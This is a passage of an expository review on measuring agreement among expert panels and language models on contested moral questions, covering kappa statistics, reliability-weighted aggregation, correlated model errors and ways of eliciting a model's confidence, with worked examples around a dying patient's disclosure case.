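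Suppose five physicians consider four cases in which a family asks them not to tell the patient, and the numbers who would tell the patient anyway are 5, 4, 1 and 0. Five people form ten pairs, all of which agree in the two unanimous cases. In each of the other two cases, the four physicians in the majority form six agreeing pairs. *P* is therefore (1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 0.8. Half of the 20 votes are for telling, so *P*ₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. This is at the top of the "moderate" range on the scale that Mugu and colleagues use.

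Suppose instead that the numbers for telling are 5, 5, 4 and 4. Pairs of physicians agree just as often as before, so *P* is still 0.8. But 18 of the 20 votes are for telling, which raises *P*ₑ to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and lowers kappa to −0.11. Anyone who saw only this kappa might think the physicians had been guessing, even though no more than one dissented on each case. A variant called PABAK avoids this problem by fixing chance agreement at one half when there are two possible answers, and it gives 0.6 for both sets of votes.

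Either version gives a single figure for the whole set, but a researcher needs the votes on each case to test whether a model is less confident where experts disagree.

### Why the experts disagree

A low kappa can come from real moral disagreement, but also from unclear cases or careless raters. If all 25 experts think the woman should be told but five of them answer at random, two or three of those five will usually vote for silence, and the entropy will be near 0.5 bits.

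A good way to test panellists for carelessness is to mix some of the same cases into a new set a few weeks later. People who thought about their answers will mostly repeat them, while people who clicked at random will change about half. Panellists who were torn may also change their answers, so it helps to have recorded everyone's confidence the first time. Some carelessness is visible straight away. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) dropped 11 participants who had always chosen the first option or always chosen the second.

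Training annotators may also increase their agreement. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared annotators' agreement in three collections of texts labelled for moral content. For labels about care and harm, PABAK was 0.71 and 0.67 in the two collections with trained annotators and 0.33 in the one with crowd workers. The texts also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

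To check whether unclear wording caused a split, the researcher can ask panellists what they assumed about the case, then add the missing fact and poll them again. Suppose the new version says that the woman has told a nurse she wants to know everything. If the vote moves from 15–10 to 23–2, much of the first split came from guesses about her wishes.

A split that remains after these checks is probably a moral disagreement. The same people's votes on other cases can also help confirm this. If the ten who favour silence also defer to families in other cases, they probably share a view about what families may decide, because careless answers would not show that pattern.

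### What the existing expert references can support

The philosophers' survey is the best existing reference for comparing a model's confidence with a split among experts, because it is large and reports how many chose each answer. It also shows how little philosophers agree about moral theory. In the survey, 37.0% accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32.1% toward deontology, which starts from duties and rights, and 30.6% toward consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Respondents could pick more than one theory, and no theory was the only choice of more than 25.0%. If a model is 90% confident in any one of these theories, its confidence far exceeds the share of philosophers who favour that theory.

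But the survey's questions are abstract, so the answers don't show what philosophers would tell the dying woman's doctor. The answers can also go out of date. Among philosophers in departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, the share who would not switch the trolley rose from 7.6% to 11.9% in eleven years. The results are also public, so a model that predicts them accurately may only have memorized them. Bourget and Chalmers don't offer the figures as a guide to philosophical truth, because they think it's unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

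The physicians in the study by Mugu and colleagues answered questions much closer to the dying woman's, and their kappa was 0.77. If yes and no answers were about equally common, a single physician dissenting in about a dozen of the 44 cases, with all five agreeing in the rest, would produce that kappa. Cases like these are useful for finding a model's errors on questions where doctors agree. In one, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-emergency surgery. Google's Gemini first said that the surgeon could proceed, although no parent had consented.

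Five physicians are too few to show how contested a case is, though. If doctors in general were evenly divided, a panel of five would still vote 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 more than a third of the time. Mugu and colleagues also took the majority's answer as the consensus and rewrote their prompts until the models' answers stopped moving closer to it. ChatGPT matched the majority in 27 of the 44 cases before the rewriting and in 39 afterward. Because they revised and tested the prompts on the same cases, the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

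For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, rather than giving verdicts. About 64% of them had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. A second expert could add to the list or edit it. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

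The criteria are meant to be fair to either conclusion. In a test on 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets of arguments scored about the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A model could therefore score well on the dying woman's case whether it favoured telling her or staying silent, as long as it addressed her claim to the truth, her family's fears and the other considerations the experts had listed. The scores help show whether a model has noticed the reasons on each side. But they don't record how many experts favoured each conclusion, so we can't compare them with a model's 90% confidence.

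Even as a measure of reasoning, the criteria depend on who wrote them. The project's own rule is that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without being tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, judged that 44% of the 11,450 public criteria broke this rule. After they had language models rewrite those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

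Part of that rise was predictable, because broader criteria are easier to meet. The rewritten test also separates models less well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The new scores show that a model can lose many points by leaving out one philosopher's preferred way of making an argument, but given these limits, they don't show that models reason as well as philosophers. Having a second expert edit the list reduces the reliance on one philosopher's preferences less than having 25 experts write separately would.

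Kilov and colleagues studied whether people and models notice what matters morally when a story also contains irrelevant detail. They wrote 12 new cases, collected three philosophers' responses to each, and kept only the best response per case. The final set came from nine philosophers. Lay judges rated these responses no better than the best ones from members of the public. Philosophers' reasoning may therefore not impress other people, but lay ratings are a poor test of whether a verdict is right. Keeping one response per case also removed any disagreement among the philosophers, though three responses would have been too few to measure it.

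One expert's advice cannot show how much experts disagree. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. Readers who didn't know the source rated the two about equally useful. When they had to choose, 57% of their choices went to GPT-4. Academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split or a clear preference for Appiah.

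The comparison shows that a model can write advice people find useful, but not whether other experts would have agreed with Appiah or with GPT-4. The 17 academics and clergy who took part could have helped answer that if they had voted on what the letter writers should do, but they judged how useful the advice was instead.

### What a majority label leaves out

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 studies of models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only ten assessed whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept.

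When researchers turn a panel's votes into a single correct answer, votes of 24 to 1 and 15 to 10 both become "tell her". A model then gets its best Brier score by being 100% confident in that answer on both questions, so the score rewards it for ignoring disagreement. If the vote is 13 to 12, one panellist switching sides would change the "correct" answer.

Majorities can also contradict one another. Suppose another panel of 25 agrees that a doctor should tell the woman if and only if she would want to know and her wish outweighs her family's. Nine panellists think both conditions are met, eight think only the first is, and eight think only the second is. Each condition has a 17 to 8 majority, which implies that the doctor should tell her. But only the nine who accept both conditions would tell her, so the panel votes 16 to 9 against it. Snoswell and colleagues argue that different ways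 of combining judgments give different results, with no way to choose among them, and that the combined view may be inconsistent.

Statistical models of rater disagreement keep more of the information. Skorski and Landowska used a version of the Dawid–Skene model, which treats the correct label as unknown and estimates how reliable each rater is. In its simple form, the method starts with a guess, such as the majority's labels, and checks how often each rater matches it. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to raters who match more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

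Suppose two raters who are right 90% of the time say that a text expresses concern about harm, and three who are right 60% of the time say that it doesn't. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the two are right are (0.9 / 0.1)² / (0.6 / 0.4)³, or 24 to 1. A majority vote would choose "no", but the statistical model puts the probability of "yes" at 96%.

This works well when there is one correct label and raters sometimes miss it, as may often be the case when they judge whether a text expresses a moral concern. It is riskier for moral verdicts. If ten panellists regularly side with families and fifteen with patients, the calculation will tend to treat the ten as unreliable and discount their votes, producing near certainty on the questions that divide the panel.

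Without deciding who is right, a researcher can estimate the share of qualified people who would tell the woman. If every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the vote, then after a 15 to 10 vote there is an 84% chance that most qualified people would tell her, and a 95% chance that the share is between about 40% and 77%. A model's 70% would therefore be compatible with this panel if it is read as a forecast of the share of experts who would tell her.

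## Using agreement among models in place of experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024), three language models answered 1,248 questions each, while each of the 12 physicians answered about 125. Models can also answer questions that no panel has considered. Agreement among several models might therefore serve as a measure of how settled a question is. By that measure, 90% confidence would seem reasonable if five models all said that the doctor should tell the dying woman, and too high if they split 3 to 2.

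Researchers combine models' answers in three main ways. Suppose five models rate how acceptable it would be to tell the woman, from 0 to 1, and give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. A majority vote is 4 to 1 for telling her, but it ignores how strong each rating is. Averaging the ratings gives 0.62, but a single extreme rating can move the average a long way. Without the 0.1, it would be 0.75. The third method gives more weight to models that seem more reliable.

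### Weighting models by estimated reliability

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, applied the third method to 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. It works much like the Dawid–Skene model, but with scores instead of yes-or-no labels:

1. Each model scores each dilemma from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable), once for each of five moral outlooks, such as deontology or common sense.
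2. The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label under each outlook, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". It also assumes that a model's scores form one bell curve for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones, both cut off at 0 and 1. At the start, every model's curves have averages of 0.8 and 0.2.
3. For each dilemma, the method starts from even odds and works out how much likelier each model's score would be if the label were "acceptable". Multiplying these ratios together gives the probability that the dilemma is acceptable.
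4. Using those probabilities as weights, the method re-estimates the average and spread of each model's two curves.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing. A final probability above 0.5 counts as "acceptable".

A model has more influence if its two curves are far apart and narrow. In a run with four models, GPT-4o mini ended with averages of 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, while Llama 2 13B ended with 0.53 and 0.40. If GPT-4o mini gives a dilemma 0.7 and Llama 2 gives it 0.4, the final curves can be used to combine the scores. The first score is about 7.8 times as likely if the dilemma is acceptable as if it is unacceptable, and the second is about 0.6 times as likely. The combined odds that the dilemma is acceptable are about 4.8 to 1, or a probability of 0.83, compared with a plain average of 0.55.

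To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model matched the group's verdicts better than any real model, because its extreme scores pulled the average toward them. Under the weighted method, it had almost no effect on the verdicts.

The test shows that the method can ignore a voter whose answers are unrelated to everyone else's. But the method can't remove an error that most of the models share, because it gives more weight to models that fit the group's pattern. Multiplying the ratios also treats the models as independent, so adding an exact copy of GPT-4o mini to the example would raise the probability from 0.83 to 0.97 without adding any information.

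Yuan and colleagues say they are seeking "coherence over correctness", and they retrained part of Llama 2 to bring it closer to the consensus. This may help make models consistent. But if researchers retrain models that differ from the consensus to match it, later agreement among those models is weaker evidence.

They also compared the consensus with ratings of 400 dilemmas by people recruited online. When the raters found a dilemma totally moral or totally immoral, the consensus matched them 68% of the time on deontology and 78% on utilitarianism. Over all 400, the figures were 56% and 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The raters weren't experts, but if the consensus also fails to match experts on ambiguous cases, it is a poor substitute for a panel where researchers most need one.

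### Why five models do not count as five votes

Models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them in similar ways, so they often make the same mistakes. The rule that reduced 25 experts to about seven independent ones therefore applies to them too. With an average error correlation of *r*, *n* voters count as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The rule comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*. A correlation of *r* between votes multiplies that by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because errors that voters share don't cancel out. The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

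Five models with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 count as only about 1.5 independent models, or 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6). Adding more models barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Here that limit is about 1.7.

| Number of models | Independent votes if *r* = 0.2 | If *r* = 0.4 | If *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
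| 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 13.6% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%.

Suppose all five models say that the doctor should tell the woman, and that each is right 80% of the time on such questions. If the models were independent, the odds in favour of telling would be 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If together they count as about 1.5 independent votes, the odds are roughly 8 to 1, a credence of about 0.88.

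Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven families. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, *r* was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted if the models were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% predicted under independence.

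Kohli also tried weighting the models by reliability, including with a version of Dawid–Skene. This closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent models, even when the weights could use the correct answers.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two replies was better. With that much overlap, the three count as about 1.4 independent models. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

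The majority can be right most of the time even when the count of independent votes is low. The majority of those three models was right 93% of the time. Five smaller models counted as twice as many independent votes (2.8), but their majority was right only about 70% of the time. The formula measures how much the other models' opinions add to the first, but it doesn't measure how accurate the first one is.

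Nobody can calculate *r* directly for contested moral questions, because that requires knowing which answers are errors. Five accurate, independent models and five models with the same bias could produce identical votes. A researcher has to use a value of *r* measured on questions with known answers and assume that models' moral errors overlap to a similar degree.

### Agreement where the answers are known

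Asking one model the same question repeatedly also produces agreement, but only among that model's own answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. On 30 hard competition problems in mathematics, the most common of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, compared with 70% for the most common answer from four different models, each asked once.

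Agreement between models worked much better as a confidence signal in mathematics than in graduate-level science. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Liu's four models were unanimous about 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right. That figure is imprecise because it appears to be based on only about 26 of the 198 questions, six of which the models got wrong.

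Liu's explanation is that when four models all fail to solve a mathematics problem, they usually give different wrong numbers, so they don't appear to agree. In science, models sometimes give the same wrong answer because of a shared misconception or habit, such as reporting a result in the textbook's usual unit when the question requires another.

Yes-or-no moral questions are worse in this respect than either subject, because they have only one wrong answer. If four models are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.47, then under Liu's formula all four are wrong together on 6.4% of questions. When the question is whether to tell the woman, models that are all wrong must give the same answer, so unanimous answers are right only about 91% of the time. If each wrong model instead had a 50% chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer, and otherwise gave a wrong answer that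 no other model gave, all four would agree on a wrong answer only 0.4% of the time, and unanimous answers would be right more than 99% of the time.

The results are more discouraging when one model agrees with itself. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 people asked models each question 50 times. On GPQA, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate.

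Some of that consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases. A model that picks "tell her" 99 times out of 100 may therefore be influenced partly by which option came first, much as philosophers are by which boxcar case they read first. Researchers should vary the order of the options before treating the repetition as a sign of anything else.

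Ding also ran a small check across companies. On questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected by chance. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the excess could have been due to chance. Some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, in which case the models were agreeing on a right answer.

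### Agreement on moral questions

On medical ethics, models agree with each other much more than physicians do. The three models that Soffer and colleagues tested, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, gave the same answer 76.8% of the time. Two physicians agreed 55.9% of the time, and a physician and a model agreed 57.9% of the time.

The three models Soffer and colleagues tested matched a physician only about as often as another physician would, so their agreement with each other didn't bring them much closer to doctors' views. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' consistency might make them useful as consultants, but it also hid disagreements among physicians. Some physicians argued for exceptions to confidentiality for a teenager seeking advice on sexual health, but all three models favoured strict confidentiality, so someone relying on the models alone would have treated the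 question as settled.

The models also wrote the multiple-choice questions, using topics from a professional ethics manual. They may have written options that are easy for models to choose between. The 12 physicians came from different countries and specialties, so some of their disagreement may reflect local law and custom.

Models' broader priorities are even more alike. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, with possible responses that each expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence, and recorded how often each model chose each value. The resulting value profiles of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.99, even though five of the models were American and five Chinese. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

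Two models can have the same profile and still disagree on individual cases, for example if both choose benevolence 20% of the time but in different dilemmas. People's profiles were also noisier, because each person answered about 110 questions and most models answered 15,000. More tellingly, the average of the 47 people's profiles had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average. The models' profiles resembled the average person's but showed almost none of the variation between people. If the same is true of experts, a group of models could predict the majority's verdict on the dying woman without showing that ten of the 25 experts disagree.

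Some evidence suggests that models tend to disagree with each other on contested questions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios. The models all agreed on 79 and split on 21, and most of the 21 were cases that philosophers already dispute. But Madur wrote the scenarios alone and judged which ones were disputed without an expert panel. The study also doesn't show how many of the 79 scenarios the models agreed on would divide experts.

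Madur also tested whether the models still disagreed when they reasoned before answering. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Chance alone would likely have produced some rise, since Madur had selected those scenarios because the models split on them the first time. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement barely changed.

### The same verdict for different reasons

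Models can also agree on a verdict for reasons that differ from people's. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 short moral questions. Three leading models agreed with each other on 91.2% of verdicts, and the human annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%.

In one question, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models, responding to the theft, called it morally wrong.

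Machidon and colleagues asked people and language models which moral principles were broken by everyday wrongs. For each pair of respondents, they divided the number of principles both had chosen by the number either had chosen. This overlap averaged 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between a person and a model. People's reasons therefore differed from each other's nearly as much as from the models', while the models' reasons were more alike. A model's written reasons may also not be what produced its verdict.

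An adviser's reasons affect whether their verdict changes when the facts do. One adviser may want the doctor to tell the woman because hiding the truth is dishonest, and another because she would want to know. If she says that she would rather let her children handle everything, the second adviser will probably change their verdict, but the first may not. Five models that all gave the first reason would still agree with each other in a case where many experts had changed their verdict.

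### An audit of five models on medical ethics

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues reported an audit of both agreement among five models and each model's confidence. They wrote 60 cases about clinical practice, technology, research and public health, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action. Each model answered every case three times and gave a confidence from 0 to 1 that each answer was correct.

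| Model | Answers that were "yes" | Cases with the same answer all three times | Median stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 95% | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 90% | 0.95 |

Claude had the lowest median confidence, although it never changed an answer. Gemini had the highest and gave inconsistent answers in one case out of ten. A user can therefore learn little from stated confidence about which model is more likely to give the same answer again.

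Claude refused to answer one case, which left 59 for comparing models. Any two models agreed 79.0% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. All five agreed on 32 cases, and they split 4 to 1 on 19 and 3 to 2 on 8.

These figures depend heavily on which models are in the group. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that usually answered "no", gave a different answer from the other four in 13 of the 19 cases that split 4 to 1. All five models agreed on 32 of the 59 cases, but without Llama the remaining four agreed on 45. A researcher who used splits to identify contested questions would have found 27 with Llama in the group and 14 without it.

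The splits also didn't match the researchers' ratings of difficulty. The models split on 9 of the 17 cases rated easy, 14 of the 34 rated medium and 4 of the 8 rated hard. This is only weak evidence against using splits to find contested questions, because the groups are small, a case can be hard without being contested, and none of the three researchers who rated the cases was a trained ethicist.

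Mitsuyama and colleagues did not calculate calibration because they had not defined correct answers. They could have used the majority answer of the five models as the answer key, but that would have rewarded a model for being confident in the majority answer even when it was wrong.

The researchers could still have tested whether confidence was lower on the 27 cases where the models split than on the 32 where they agreed. But the published figures give each model's confidence only over all its answers, so they don't show whether any model was less sure on the split cases. Even if confidence had been lower there, the result would have shown only that it tracks disagreement among models, because no expert panel voted on the cases.

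The cases were also short, with a median of 18 words, so they left out many facts a doctor would ask about. The instructions told the models to lower their confidence when an answer depended on assumptions or incomplete information. Gemini's median confidence of 0.95 seems inconsistent with that instruction.

### What agreement among models can be used for

A split between models is easy to find and gives a researcher reason to look at a question more closely. If some models would tell the dying woman and others would not, the researcher should first check that the split doesn't come from one weak model or from the order of the options. The researcher can then check whether the case is missing a fact, such as what she wants to know, before putting it to a panel.

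Agreement among models is a poor reason to skip asking experts. Suppose models agree on 800 of 1,000 questions and split on 200. A researcher could send experts all 200, plus a random 100 of the 800 to estimate how many contested questions the models agree on. If the experts are clearly divided on 30 of those 100, about 240 of the 800 are contested. That is more than the researcher could have found by checking only the 200 questions on which the models split, even if experts were divided on every one.

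Comparing models can also reveal one with an unusual habit, like Llama's tendency to answer "no", but it doesn't show that the unusual model is wrong. If that model is the only one trained mostly on texts from places where families decide what patients hear, it may be the only one that reflects the views of the ten experts who would stay silent.

Agreement between models can even help show that a model's confidence is inaccurate without an answer key. Suppose two models give the same answers to 50 questions, with average confidences of 77% and 90%. They have the same share of right answers, so at least one of those averages must be off by at least 6.5 points. The argument also works if confidence means the share of experts who would agree, since that share doesn't depend on which model gave the answer. But it can't show which model is further off, and both could be far too confident.

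## Obtaining a model's confidence on a moral question

Researchers need to measure a model's confidence before they can compare it with that of experts or other models. They can ask the model for a number, study its wording, read the probabilities it computes, or ask the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. On a moral question, these methods can give very different figures for the same model.

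Suppose a researcher gives a new model the dying woman's case, and the model answers that the doctor should tell her. The researcher then measures the model's confidence in four ways.

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 85% | How likely is it, by the model's own report, that telling her is right? |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.97 | How likely is the model to pick "tell her" if it has to choose at once? |
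| Repeated sampling | 10 out of 10 for telling | How often does it pick "tell her" when asked again? |
| Predicted split | 60 to 40 | How would 100 experts divide, by the model's estimate? |

These figures are all compatible. A doctor who thinks a drug is 85% likely to be the best choice will prescribe it every time, and a model with a credence of 0.85 can likewise give the same answer ten times. An answer with a probability of 0.97 will come up ten times in a row about 74% of the time. A predicted split of 60 to 40 also fits a credence of 0.85, since a 15 to 10 vote can support a credence of 0.88.

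The choice of measure still greatly affects how closely the model's confidence appears to track the panel's agreement. Its token probability is 37 points higher than the panel's 60% majority would justify, but its predicted split matches the panel's exactly.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, from 0 to 100%. The question should specify that the number is a credence, because "how confident are you?" could also mean "how many experts would agree?"

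Asking a model to state its confidence can work well on factual questions. Tian and colleagues tested several chatbots from 2023, comparing the confidence each model stated with the probability of each answer as estimated from ten samples. On science exam questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error was 0.26 with the sampled probabilities and 0.23 when it stated its confidence in a single answer. When it proposed four answers and gave a probability for each, the error fell to 0.07. Having it reason step by step first did not improve its calibration.

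For a yes-or-no moral question, the researcher can ask the model for a probability for each answer and check that the two add up to 100%. If the model gives 85% to telling the woman and 30% to staying silent, the figures can't be read as probabilities, because they add up to 115%.

Later results on factual questions are less encouraging. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence in the models it audited averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

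### Ratings that cluster at 8 and 9

A small model's confidence ratings on moral dilemmas show a similar pattern. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 31 variants of the trolley problem to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Fifteen variants changed the means of diverting the trolley, such as a lever, a bribe or a military order, and the other 16 changed who the people were. The researchers recorded the verdict and the confidence out of 10 from one response to each variant.

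Of the 31 ratings, 27 were 8 or 9. Nineteen responses recommended diverting the trolley, one recommended doing nothing, and eleven gave no definite recommendation. Seven of those eleven still had a confidence rating of 8. In the basic lever version, for example, the response concluded that the decision depends on one's moral perspective and gave a rating of 8, which can't be a credence in a verdict because the response didn't reach one.

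The ratings were somewhat informative. They averaged 8.5 for responses that gave a verdict and 7.4 for those that didn't. All 20 responses with a verdict had ratings of 8 or 9, while four of those without one had ratings below 8. But each variant had only one response, so some of that gap could be chance, and the sorting into verdicts was partly automated and involved several borderline cases. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may use the scale better.

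If the new model gives 80 to 90% on nearly every moral question, a researcher can learn little about the dying woman's case from its answer of 85%. To check whether the model does this, the researcher has to ask it many questions, including some that experts consider settled.

### Whether models act on their stated confidence

If a model's stated confidence is a real credence, it should affect what the model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with factual questions that models could either answer or skip. A right answer earned 1 point, skipping earned 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty of λ points, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100. With confidence *c*, the expected score from answering is

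*c* − (1 − *c*)λ

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and skipping scores 0, then answering has an expected score above zero only if the model's confidence *c* is greater than λ / (1 + λ). A model that is 85% confident should therefore answer when the penalty is 5 points, because the threshold is 83%, and skip the question when the penalty is 10, because the threshold is 91%.

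As penalties for wrong answers rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, but they kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. On a very hard set of expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini averaged −0.54 on a scale where skipping everything scores 0. Applying the formula to its stated confidence to decide which questions to answer would have raised its score to −0.09. The stated confidence was therefore useful, although skipping every question would have scored slightly better.

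Other evidence suggests that models use some kind of confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also changed the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they raised it and more when they lowered it.

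The two results are compatible, because a model may skip the questions it is least sure of without skipping more of them as the penalty for mistakes rises. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did adjust when the instructions included a confidence threshold, whereas a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what stated confidence predicts. Eight models answered factual questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

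Kumaran measured the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model stood by had a higher confidence rating than one it withdrew, and the chance that a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 in both cases. On average, the first figure was 0.16 higher than the second. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted which answers the model would withdraw, but was no better than chance at predicting which were wrong.

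Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer. If that is also true of moral questions, the doctor may learn more from the 85% about whether the model would stick to "tell her" than about how strong the reasons for telling her are. Researchers could test whether stated confidence predicts how readily a model withdraws its answer to a contested question, since they wouldn't need to know the correct answer.

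Varying the penalty is harder in ethics. A model with a credence of 0.85 that telling the woman is right should recommend telling her unless a mistaken disclosure would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as a mistaken silence. But a researcher who makes disclosure more harmful in the story may also change whether it is right, so the model's recommendation could change because its moral judgment changed, not because it became more cautious.

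### Words of certainty

Most users never ask the model for a number. They read that the doctor "should probably" tell the woman, or that telling her is "clearly" right. A researcher can ask the model to choose from a fixed list of phrases, such as "likely" or "almost certain", and convert the phrase to a number. This number, like a percentage the model states directly, is supposed to be the model's credence.

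Tian and colleagues tried two ways of converting phrases into probabilities. One used the probabilities that 123 people in a social media survey attached to each phrase. The other used how often the model was right when it chose that phrase on a separate set of questions. For ChatGPT on the science questions, the calibration error was 0.17 with the survey's probabilities and 0.06 with the observed accuracy. Accuracy can't be observed on contested moral questions, so only the survey method, the less accurate of the two, is available for them.

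A single number also makes a phrase look more precise than it is. People use "high confidence" for a range, such as 80 to 100%, and different people understand the same phrase differently. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities. For example, "maybe" could be a curve that peaks at 50%, with about 69% of its area between 25% and 75%. If the model says that the doctor should "maybe" tell the woman, panel majorities of 60% and 70% both fall within that range.

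Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by counting confident and uncertain words in its ordinary replies. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) subtracted the number of uncertain words, such as "perhaps", from the number of confident ones, such as "clearly", per 100 words. They gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit, then retold the dilemmas without changing the central conflict. When a dilemma was retold in the third person, the models' explanations became more confident, but only by about one word in 1,200.

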